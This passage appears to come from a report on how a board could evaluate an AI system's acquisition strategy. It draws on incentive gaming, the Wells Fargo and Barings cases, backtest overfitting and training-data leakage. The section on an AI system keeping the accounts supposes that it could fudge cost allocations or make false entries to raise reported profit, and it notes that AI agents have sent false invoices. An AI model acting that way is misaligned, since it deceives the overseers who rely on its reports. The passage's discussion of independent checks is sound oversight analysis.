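Instead of relying on the share price, the manufacturer's directors could set their own target, such as $300 million a year in merger savings by the third year. Boards of large companies already tie much of their executives' pay to goals like this. Researchers have found that when pay depends on a measure, executives respond to it, partly in ways that boards didn't want. It is harder to establish how much harm this does.

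### Results that land just above the goal

*Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) compares the goals in executives' pay contracts with the results their companies later reported. The data cover 750 large companies over 15 years, according to Washington University, where two of the researchers worked. Many more companies narrowly beat their goal than narrowly missed it. For example, many hit their profit goal exactly or beat it by a penny a share, but very few fell a penny short.

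Suppose a company's goal is to earn $5.00 a share. Earnings depend on the weather, exchange rates and many other things that nobody controls to the penny, so the company should be about as likely to earn $4.99 as $5.01. If 100 companies finish within a penny or two of their goals, about 50 should be above and 50 below. If 80 are above, something has probably moved about 30 of them from below the goal to above it. A researcher can work this out without knowing anything about the companies' businesses.

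But the method doesn't identify which 30 companies moved, or how they did it. Managers who are close to a goal may adjust the accounts or cut useful spending, but they may also work harder in the last few weeks, which is what the board wanted. Directors may also have chosen a goal they knew management could barely reach. Bunching can only reveal manipulation close to the goal. If a chief executive is certain to miss this year's goal and shifts extra costs into this year to make next year's easier, nothing unusual appears near the goal.

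Hard work is unlikely to explain all of it, given other evidence in Bennett and colleagues' 2015 draft. Companies that narrowly beat an earnings-per-share goal spent less on research and development and had unusually high accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash received or paid. Companies that narrowly beat a profit goal spent less on selling and administration, though that could be thrift. Companies that narrowly beat one goal were also more likely to beat the next. This doesn't fit well with the idea that managers borrow profit from the following year, since borrowing should make the next goal harder to reach. Perhaps they borrow again, or perhaps these companies are better run.

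### Vesting dates and investment

Bunching can't show that pay caused a particular cut in spending. Boards choose pay to suit the company, so a link between short-term pay and low investment might only mean that companies with few good projects use more short-term pay.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2012) avoids much of this problem. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that can't be sold until they "vest" on a set date. Many executives sell soon afterward, so they have more reason to care about the share price in a quarter when a lot of their equity vests. The board set those dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how good the company's investment opportunities are that quarter.

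When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2 percent of the company's assets, which is 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies gave more optimistic earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts.

The main objection is that a cut in investment may be a good decision, because an executive about to sell shares has a reason to cancel bad projects as well as good ones. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) accepts that evidence of incentives changing executives' decisions does not show that those changes destroy value. It therefore examines share buybacks and acquisitions that coincided with vesting, and finds that the companies' shares did worse over the next few years. The manufacturer's directors could apply this without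 reading any of the merger analysis, by checking whether anyone who gains from the announcement can sell shares soon after it.

### What finance chiefs admit to

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said they would sacrifice long-term value to keep earnings smooth. To meet an earnings target, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if this cost the company a little value.

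Managers would rather take actions such as postponing a project than use the discretion that accounting rules allow. Auditors won't object to the postponement, because accounts that show it are correct.

The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and they may have been unusually nervous about accounting so soon after the Enron scandal. But their answers make them look bad, so if they weren't fully truthful, the real figures are probably higher.

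The survey doesn't measure how much value companies lose, but *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry 2023) estimates the loss to the whole economy. American companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterward, and managers who just missed the forecasts were paid less. In Terry's model of economic growth, which incorporates these patterns, pressure to meet profit targets slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1 percent.

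However, the same pressure raises the value of companies by about 1 percent, because it disciplines managers whose interests conflict with those of shareholders. Much of the benefit of research goes to other companies and to customers, so shareholders bear only part of the loss when a company does less of it. A board that looks after its shareholders could therefore be right to set profit targets even though the economy would grow faster without them. The estimate depends heavily on the model. In a 2017 draft, Terry put the loss of growth at 0.1 percent a year, twice the published figure.

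Graham and Terry studied earnings targets in general and analysts' forecasts, not goals that boards had set. A board can choose a better measure than quarterly profit, but the next case suggests that choosing one is harder than it sounds.

### Wells Fargo: a correct count of unwanted accounts

Holmström used the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of rewards that pull effort toward the wrong task. The bank's independent directors later investigated its sales practices with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes in detail what the board saw and when.

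The bank's branch division, the Community Bank, set targets for how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, its staff sold each day. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012, about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a banker $250 for the quarter, and 13 could earn $800. Some staff broke the rules, in some cases by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. They blamed pressure from their managers more often than they blamed the bonuses.

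In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, Carrie Tolstedt warned that a bank that looked at "one metric alone" would encourage worthless sales. Tolstedt ran the Community Bank from 2007. The division also tracked its funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. That rate fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, a sign of the problem years before newspapers reported it.

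In 2010 the bank began cutting the bonuses of district managers whose funding rate was below 85 percent. After the minimum had risen to 87.5 percent, the head of the Arizona region told a manager to stay above it, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Other staff moved customers' money between accounts so that the new ones looked funded. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million accounts that may have been unauthorized and funded this way.

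Gaming didn't make the funding rate useless. The investigators recalculated it for Los Angeles, one of the worst areas, without the suspect accounts, and the trend was much the same. But the directors' information came mostly from other figures:

| Date | What directors saw | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Long quarterly audit papers that grouped sales cases with embezzlement and other staff misconduct | A 2004 internal memo projected 680 cases of staff gaming sales that year, up from 63 in 2000 |
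| February 2015 | A cut in the risk rating for sales practices from high to medium, and audits that rated the controls effective | 1,293 staff had left over sales misconduct in 2014 |
| April 2015 | A report card rating 93 percent of branches "Acceptable", and a 10 percent fall in complaints to the ethics line about sales quality | The total number of dismissals |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals from one investigation | 2,522 departures over sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014 together |
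| May 2016 | Correct figures for 2014 and 2015 | The total since 2011, about 5,300, which they learned from a settlement with regulators in September |

Most of these figures measured the bank's response to the misconduct, not how much misconduct there was. Management could present each dismissal as evidence that the controls worked. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 percent of branch staff a year for such violations, he took it as good news about the other 99 percent, although the figure counted only the people the bank had caught. Internal auditors checked whether the detection system worked as designed and concluded that it did. Profit wouldn't have helped the directors either, because nobody at the bank thought the misconduct had a material effect on its accounts.

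The figure of 230 is the most revealing. The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of dismissals, and a draft of the presentation gave it as about 1 percent of staff. Tolstedt's division and the bank's lawyers reviewed the draft on a call, and the 1 percent figure was removed. None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. The emails suggest that Tolstedt's risk officer called the figure unreliable and that Tolstedt backed her.

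About 70 percent of the 230 dismissed employees had changed customers' telephone numbers, mainly so that the bank's quality surveys couldn't reach those customers. The other 30 percent had faked the funding of accounts. So all the dismissals that the directors heard about were for cheating on the checks meant to stop employees from gaming the sales target.

Members of the risk committee found the April presentation superficial and felt blindsided in May. But in February 2016 most directors still thought the problem was mainly in Southern California and had led to about 230 dismissals. The pay committee accepted Stumpf's recommendation to treat Tolstedt like the other senior executives.

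The directors were investigating their own board, so they had an interest in finding that management had misled them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objects that the investigation largely ignores the board's part. The directors did concede that the board should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The surviving emails are better evidence than the directors' recollections.

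### Barings: profits that did not exist

Wells Fargo's branches had actually opened the accounts they counted, whereas Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because one of its traders had invented his results.

Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures business in Singapore. His official job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying contracts on one and selling matching contracts on the other. The two positions offset each other, so the trade carried little risk. In fact he was making large bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and hiding the losses in a secret account. *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study, takes these figures from the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the official inquiry:

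| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million |

Leeson produced the profits by trading with himself. On 20 January 1995, for example, the secret account bought 6,984 contracts from an official account at a price of 18,950. In the books, the average price became 19,019, so the official account seemed to have sold for 69 points more than it had. This added ¥240 million to the official account's profit, and the secret account took the matching loss. Five sets of entries like this added a net ¥2.2 billion to reported profit within a week.

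He could do this because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Statistical tests for telling skill from luck would have been useless here, however long the record, because they work only if the reported results are real.

Barings' managers in London had plenty of reasons to be suspicious. *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995) reports that they knew over 60 percent of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business came from Leeson's supposedly low-risk trades. None of them asked how such a safe trade could earn so much, or why larger rivals weren't doing the same. Peter Baring, the former chairman, told the inquiry that he found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the bank also appeared to be lending more than £300 million to clients who had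 put up only about £31 million in collateral (Hansard, 1995).

The Barings inquiry concluded that the trading wasn't especially complex and that people had failed to do their jobs. Its first lesson for managers was that they must fully understand the businesses they run. A basic understanding of finance was enough to see that the profits were odd. But a clerk who didn't understand the trading could also have found the fraud by comparing Singapore's requests for cash with the clients' accounts. That kind of check is more useful to directors who can't follow an AI system's strategy.

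At the end of 1994 the hidden losses were a little over £200 million and the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million, so the bank might have survived if it had found the losses then. Eight weeks later the losses were £827 million, and a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that supervisors can't rely on statistical reports for warning of this kind of risk and should instead examine how a bank measures and controls its risks.

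### What two failures can't show

We know about these two cases because they ended badly. For every bank like Wells Fargo, there may be dozens whose sales targets worked reasonably well, and nobody held an inquiry into those. So a board can't use the two cases to estimate how likely a target is to go wrong. They are also poor evidence about warning signs. Plenty of honest traders have surprised their bosses with a good year, and a bank that dismisses 1 percent of its staff for misconduct might just be strict. To judge whether a sign is useful, we'd need to know how often it appears in companies where nothing is wrong.

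The selection could also hide failures, since an undiscovered fraud doesn't get an inquiry either. The two cases are good evidence about how a measure can fail. A better target might have prevented much of the trouble at Wells Fargo, but it would not have helped at Barings, because Leeson could have faked any number the bank chose to reward.

### When the AI system also keeps the accounts

If the manufacturer's AI system also did the bookkeeping, the board would depend on a system that both makes trades and records them, as Leeson did. The system would be a natural choice for the job because it already has all the data.

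The claim that nine of the system's twelve purchases have earned more than they cost depends on how the company divides shared costs. The businesses it bought now use the same factories, sales staff and computers as the rest of the company, and somebody has to decide how much to charge each of them. If the system decides, it could turn seven successes into nine without making a false entry, which would be closer to Wells Fargo than to Barings. It could also make false entries, and AI agents in business trials have already sent false invoices.

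If a developer trains a system to raise reported profit and the system controls both the business and the books, changing the books will often be easier than improving the business. A fraudulent trader has to worry about prison and usually needs other people to process his entries. Neither would necessarily restrain an AI system.

A board could have the accounts checked by a different system, which the board or its auditors control and which gains nothing from high profits. A second copy of the same model would be a weak check, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes and might accept each other's explanations too easily. Comparing the accounts with records from outside the company would be better. The company's bank can send statements directly to the auditors, customers can confirm what they owe, and somebody can count the stock. Such records existed at Barings. The Singapore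 exchange had the secret account on its own system, and London received a file about payments to the exchange that still contained information about the account, but nobody analyzed it. An AI system could make this comparison for every transaction at little cost, so this part of a board's job may well get easier.

Outside records help much less with the $4 billion purchase. A bank statement shows what the merged company spent, but merger savings are the difference between that and what the two companies would have spent separately, which nobody can observe. The directors could have an independent accountant estimate that separate spending before the deal closes, allowing for any cuts the rival had already planned. The estimate could be wrong, but management couldn't adjust it later.

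### How well the remedies work

The usual advice is to reward several measures at once. Adding measures probably helps most when they are hard to fake, or when nobody is paid on them, as with Wells Fargo's funding rate before 2010. Bennett and colleagues found that bunching was sharpest when pay depended on a single goal, which gives the advice some support, though companies that use one goal may differ from the rest in other ways. At Wells Fargo, sales made up only a third of the bonus requirements for district managers, alongside a profit measure, customer experience and, later, the funding rate. Staff learned to fake the funding and obstruct the customer surveys.

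Another remedy is to make executives wait longer for their shares. The vesting study suggests that when executives can sell affects what they do, so for a merger whose results take five years to appear, the date should fall after the fifth year. But the study compared quarters with more and less vesting, and didn't test whether longer waits lead to better decisions. They might only move the problem to a later quarter. Bennett and colleagues' 2015 draft adds to this doubt, because it found bunching at long-term goals as well as short-term ones.

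Boards can also take back pay after a failure, which is called a clawback. Wells Fargo's board took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior executives, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. It did so only after the bank had settled with its regulators, so the case shows that a board can recover the money but not that the prospect of losing it deters anyone. Barings paid bonuses in 1994 based on 1993 profits that were overstated because they left out Leeson's losses. After the collapse, it sued its auditors to recover the bonuses, as Maitland Chambers' *Barings PLC (in liquidation) & Anor v Coopers & Lybrand* (2001) describes. An AI system has no bonus to return, so a clawback would have to apply to its vendor or to the executives who rely on it.

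Independent measurement is the only one of these remedies that deals with invented results, but it has a mixed record too. A court found Deloitte & Touche negligent in auditing the Singapore business for 1992 and 1993, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003). The next auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, described the controls there as satisfactory. Barings' internal auditors did warn in August 1994 that Leeson's two jobs were "an excessive concentration of powers", and they recommended taking the record-keeping away from him. A manager promised to do it at once, but nobody did, and the bank collapsed six months later.

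The Wells Fargo board got the right numbers after it turned to the bank's ethics office. In early 2016, members of the board's audit committee wanted that office to be more involved, and in May its head sent them the true figures for 2014 and 2015. A year earlier, the risk committee had asked management for such figures and was told of 230 dismissals, although the bank's investigations unit had the figures ready.

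## Tests on past data: how well backtests predict later results

The manufacturer's directors can see a backtest before they vote, unlike the market's reaction or a savings figure. To build one, an analyst writes down a decision rule and applies it to successive past dates, using only the information available on each date. The analyst then adds up what the decisions would have earned after costs.

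Backtesting is fairly easy for a rule that trades shares, because the prices are on record and a small investor would barely have moved them. To test the AI system on twenty years of acquisitions, the analyst would give it the documents that were public the day before each announcement and check how the deals it favors turned out. The analyst would still have to choose how to define success, how to define the industry and which period to cover. Three options for each definition and five for the period make 45 versions of the test, and the analyst can report the one that looks best.

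### The best of 45 worthless strategies

Investors usually summarize a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. It works like the information ratio, with a safe asset as the benchmark. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over y years varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√y. With five years of data, the standard deviation is 0.447, so a single worthless strategy has only about a 1 percent chance of a measured ratio above 1.

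Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out what happens when a researcher tries N independent variants and keeps the best. In standard deviations, the expected best result is approximately

a + 0.577 × (b − a)

where a is the level that a normally distributed result exceeds with probability 1/N, and b is the level it exceeds with probability 1/(2.718 × N). The formula comes from the theory of extreme values. The largest of many normal draws roughly follows a known curve, the Gumbel distribution, which is centered near a and has a width of b − a. Its average lies 0.577 widths above a.

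For 45 variants, a is 2.01 and b is 2.40, so the best is expected to be 2.24 standard deviations above zero. Multiplying by 0.447 gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The same formula gives the other rows here:

| Independent variants tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 24 |

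Variants usually overlap, so they count as fewer independent trials. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in features such as trading day and holding period. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, about what the formula gives for 100 independent trials. A standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1 percent chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

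In these examples the winner goes on to earn nothing on average. It can lose money on average if results tend to reverse after a good run, because the variant that gained most from the last upswing is likely to lose the most in the reversal. Bailey and colleagues show that the backtest winner's expected results are then worse than those of the variants it beat.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the search. It compares the winning ratio with the best that luck would be expected to produce, instead of with zero:

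DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g × S + (k − 1)/4 × S²) )

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, and n is the number of periods. S₀, the best ratio expected from luck alone, is the standard deviation of the ratios across all trials multiplied by the extreme-value formula above. Φ converts the result into a probability. The remaining terms allow for returns that aren't normally distributed. The skew, g, is negative if a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses. The kurtosis, k, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for heavy tails.

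Suppose the best of 45 trials has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months. That is 0.433 per month, and S₀ is 0.289. If the analyst ignores the search and sets S₀ to zero, the formula gives 99.9 percent. With the correct S₀, it gives 86 percent, below the 95 percent that statisticians usually want. If the returns also have a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the result drops to 77 percent.

The correction for skew works only if the data include some of the large losses, so the formula would give a very high score to the faked fund records described earlier.

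### What happened to 888 algorithms and 215 bank products

In 2016, Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for amateur and professional programmers. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its results on at least six months of market prices recorded after its author had finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more times an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later results tended to fall short of the backtest, as the theory of overfitting predicts.

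Over only six months, though, luck alone gives the measured Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 1, even someone who knew them exactly could explain only a third of the differences in six-month results. So 2.5 percent is still low, but less so than it sounds. Volatility and the largest loss in the backtest predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did, and a machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17 percent of the differences among algorithms it hadn't seen.

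Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez (2017) studied formula-based strategies that investment banks sell to clients. From a database of about 3,000, they kept the 215 distinct strategies with enough data (Mathematical Investor, *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments*, 2017). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the strategies' median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 once they were live, between 2005 and 2015. The median strategy's ratio fell by 73 percent, and the drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

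The banks' own searching probably doesn't explain all of this. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, and over that long a bank would have to try more than 10,000 independent worthless variants to expect the best one to reach 1.20. But the designers also knew which investment styles had done well, so they benefited from thousands of trials other people had run. The live period included the 2008 financial crisis, and some real effects may have shrunk as more investors exploited them. The live results could also look better than they really were, if banks closed failing strategies before they had enough data to be included in the sample.

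LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* summarizes a 2019 follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh, in which 349 strategies from 17 banks, taken as a group, earned 0.80 percent a year above the risk-free rate from 2008 to 2017, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Those figures imply volatility of only 0.9 percent, presumably because gains and losses from luck mostly cancel out across hundreds of strategies. A company can't spread its money over 349 corporate strategies, so the 215 individual results are a better guide for a board.

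### Language models may already know the answers

A language model's training data may include text about the test period, and counting trials doesn't fix that. If the manufacturer's system was trained on text about the write-downs that followed a famous merger, it can "predict" the failure by recalling it.

Many tests of AI traders also had more ordinary problems, such as covering a few well-known stocks for less than a year. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a framework called FINSABER to test them over two decades, on stocks that were selected by fixed rules and included companies later delisted. On randomly selected stocks, simply holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for a trading system called FinAgent and −0.25 for one called FinMem. FinMem's developers had reported 2.68 for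 Tesla shares over six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran the same six months in FINSABER, FinMem scored 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with a larger one.

Those models are old, so the results are a poor guide to how well current systems trade. FINSABER also did not correct for what the models had read in training. That should have helped them, so their failure is more convincing than a success would have been. Searching through many strategies and leaked answers both tend to make backtests look better, so a poor backtest gives a board a stronger reason to reject a strategy than a good one gives it to approve.

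In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading systems that used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They ran each system on six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, chosen because the market rose by a similar amount in both, 13 to 14 percent. In the 2024 period, the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower and their total returns 50 to 72 percent lower. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models scored 85 to 93 percent on average, depending on the type of question, when asked about past prices and market events.

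The drop is large, but it comes from one pair of half-years, and the five systems are not independent tests because they share a model and a market. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that performance falls with time even if nothing has leaked, because models know more about the world near their cutoff and this knowledge goes stale. The paper scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers all became known after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

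Performance should decline gradually as a model's knowledge goes stale, but drop suddenly at the cutoff if the model had been relying on memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for sudden drops, and also compared models with others that couldn't have seen the answers. They found one clear drop, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five models that had looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, though the tests could have missed small effects. Performance tends to fall after the cutoff, but it is still unclear how much of the fall comes from memorized answers.

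A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a backtest score. Suppose an honest forecast gives a merger a 50 percent chance of success and the merger succeeds, for a squared error of 0.25. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75 percent, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.0625. Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that the outcomes were stated in only one copy's set. At the highest dose of leaked outcomes, the gain from leakage was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest. Leakage helps most with surprising outcomes, and correct forecasts of those would probably impress directors most.

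### Why the usual safeguards fail

One safeguard is to tell the model to answer as if it were a past date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with dated facts about prices, economic statistics and interest rates. GPT-5 got 76 percent right in cases where guessing would get about 27 percent, but it claimed to know only 38 percent of the facts. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of already knowing the outcome from 39 percent to 1 percent but hardly changed its accuracy, so the instruction made remembered answers look like predictions.

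Testing only on events after the developer's stated cutoff is better, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the stated date is only a guideline. When they told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the date of a summit held that month. It may have guessed the date from October newspaper coverage of the meeting. They suggest using the model's release date instead, since a model can't have learned about later events unless somebody updates it or gives it new information.

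Answers can also leak through the search engine or the questions used in a test. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, and the results were full of American politics, because the search engine had learned the association from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A system that researches an old merger through a modern search engine would benefit from the same hindsight. If somebody in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the model can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026.

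*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training separate models on text from before fixed dates. But Qian and colleagues found that small models of this kind scored close to chance on the researchers' questions, even for periods before the models' cutoffs. A board would learn little about its own system by testing one of these much weaker models.

That leaves the period after the cutoff, which *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls too short for statistically reliable conclusions about trading. The problem is worse for acquisitions, because if a merger takes five years to produce a result, a clean test needs a model at least five years old. The analyst could test a newer model on five-year-old mergers whose results have only just arrived, but the model may have been trained on several years of news about their progress.

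### Deals that nobody made

Even if the manufacturer could get a system that had no information about the past, the test would cover only deals that companies made. If the system would have bought a company that nobody bought, there is no result to score. If it would have rejected a deal that went ahead, the deal's result is known, but not what the buyer would have earned by using the money differently.

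Comparable cases are also scarce. The study of announcement returns covered more than 47,000 acquisitions, but perhaps only a few dozen were in a similar industry and involved a listed rival worth nearly a third as much as the buyer. The board would need 128 such cases to tell the system's success rate from the break-even rate.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the results of a policy that nobody has tried by reweighting records of the decisions people did make. Suppose an industry's records cover 200 chances to buy a small company. Past managers chose partly at random, with known probabilities, and the system proposes a new rule:

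| Type of target | Chances to buy | Purchases | Average gain per purchase | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 100 | 80 | $2 million | Never buy |
| Small rival | 100 | 20 | $10 million | Always buy |

The past managers gained $360 million in total, or $1.8 million per chance. To estimate the new rule's results, the analyst multiplies each recorded gain by the probability of that purchase under the new rule, divided by its probability under the old one. Purchases of suppliers get a weight of zero, and purchases of rivals get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because each represents five chances that the new rule would have taken. The estimate is 20 × 5 × $10 million = $1 billion, or $5 million per chance.

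This works only if the analyst can see why the managers bought some rivals and not others. If they used private conversations to pick the 20 most promising, the other 80 would have done worse and the estimate is too high. The estimate is also noisy, because it uses 20 results to represent 100. If the managers had never bought a rival, the weight would be 1/0 and the records would contain no information about the new rule.

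The manufacturer has that last problem, because it has never bought anything for more than $300 million. The board could use other companies' large deals, but most of those companies' reasons for choosing them are not in the data. Pricing decisions are much better suited to the method. The manufacturer can vary prices at random within a narrow range, record the probability of each price and estimate what other pricing rules would have earned.

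### The Lucas critique

Reweighting also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way under the new rule. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption is often false. Patterns in past data come from people who were responding to the policies of the time, so the patterns can change when the policies do.

Lucas was writing about the models that governments used to plan economic policy. In the data, unemployment had often been lower in years of higher inflation, partly because companies mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand and hired more people. But if a government raises inflation every year to create jobs, companies and workers come to expect it, and the extra jobs disappear.

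The same thing could happen to the acquisition system. Suppose its backtest shows that buying rivals with overlapping factories created gains of $1.5 billion on average, for a premium of $1 billion. The sellers accepted that premium when few buyers were looking for such companies. Once sellers know that the buyer will pay up to $1.5 billion extra for overlapping factories, they will hold out for more. If the premium rises to $1.4 billion, the buyer's gain falls from $500 million to $100 million, even though every figure in the backtest was correct. Competitors might also cut their prices while the merged company is busy reorganizing.

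The critique matters less for a single surprise purchase than for a rule that a company follows openly for years. But if other companies' AI systems have found the same pattern in the same data, those companies may bid for the same targets and raise the premium before the manufacturer makes its first offer. Simulated companies can include such reactions, but only in the form their designers thought of.

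### What a board could demand

The simplest demand a board can make is for a log of every variant that management tried, including the failures. A paper hosted by AQR, an investment firm, calls disclosure of discarded results the key to correcting for selection. The computers that run the tests should write the log automatically, and management shouldn't be able to edit it. The log will still be incomplete, because a language model can reject many strategies without testing them, and its developer may have tried others. But the expected best result rises slowly with the number of trials. A board that doesn't trust the log could assume a million independent trials and check whether a Sharpe ratio from five years of data is well above 2.2.

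The board could also have its auditors hold back some of the data and let management submit only one final version of the strategy to be scored on it. If management can see the score and try again, it can adjust the strategy to fit the held-back data. The company's unpublished records are better for this test than public deals, because an outside developer is unlikely to have trained a model on them. But if the AI system runs the business, it has probably already seen those records, so the auditors would have to start collecting data where the system can't access it.

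Testing a system on future events prevents leakage, because the outcomes don't exist when it makes its forecasts. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Paleka and colleagues call forecasts of unresolved questions the gold standard. Before the vote, the manufacturer's system could record the probability that the rival's largest customer renews its contract this year, or that more than a tenth of the rival's engineers resign. These forecasts test how well the system models the rival, although accurate forecasts for the first year don't guarantee an accurate one for the fifth.

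Registration has to cover every forecast the vendor makes to any client. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which a manager emails half of a list that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who got the correct forecast. If a vendor did this to 1,024 client boards with ten yes-or-no forecasts, one board would see ten correct forecasts in a row. A register of the forecasts sent to that board would show a perfect record, so detecting the fraud would require a register covering all 1,024 clients.

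A pilot creates evidence that past data lack. The manufacturer could propose a two-year joint venture with the rival at a few plants, with the directors choosing the plants so that management can't pick the easiest ones. Suppose the pilot correctly indicates 80 percent of the time whether the full merger would succeed. With a 75 percent chance of success, buying immediately is worth $125 million on average. If the company buys only after a good pilot, it has a 60 percent chance of completing a merger that succeeds and a 5 percent chance of completing one that fails, so the average rises to 0.60 × $500 million − 0.05 × $1 billion = $250 million.

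The pilot is therefore worth up to $125 million, less its running costs and whatever the manufacturer loses by waiting. If the rival's price rises by more than about $190 million during the pilot, the pilot loses its advantage. Agreeing on the later purchase price at the start would protect the manufacturer, though the rival's shareholders would want to be paid for it. A pilot at a few plants also can't show how competition authorities or the rival's biggest customers would react to the full merger, so someone would have to ask them.

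## Experiments on people who judge decisions by their results

Pilots and registered forecasts give directors results, but directors still have to draw the right conclusions from them. In experiments, people rate a decision higher when it turns out well, even when they know everything the decision maker knew.

### One operation, two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) report five experiments on how outcomes affect people's judgments of decisions. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. They knew the odds in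 both versions, so his death was no evidence of how well the physician had decided. Seven of the eight students questioned afterward said that outcomes shouldn't affect the ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

The fifth experiment is closer to a board's problem because it was about whether to keep delegating. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, sensibly switched to the half-red deck and lost again. In another, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck, switched anyway and won again. Switching after a red card was the worse choice, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck has plenty of them.

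Of the 29 students who read about the lucky classmate, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the unlucky classmate, who had made the better choice, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. All the students were taking a decision-making course that Baron taught.

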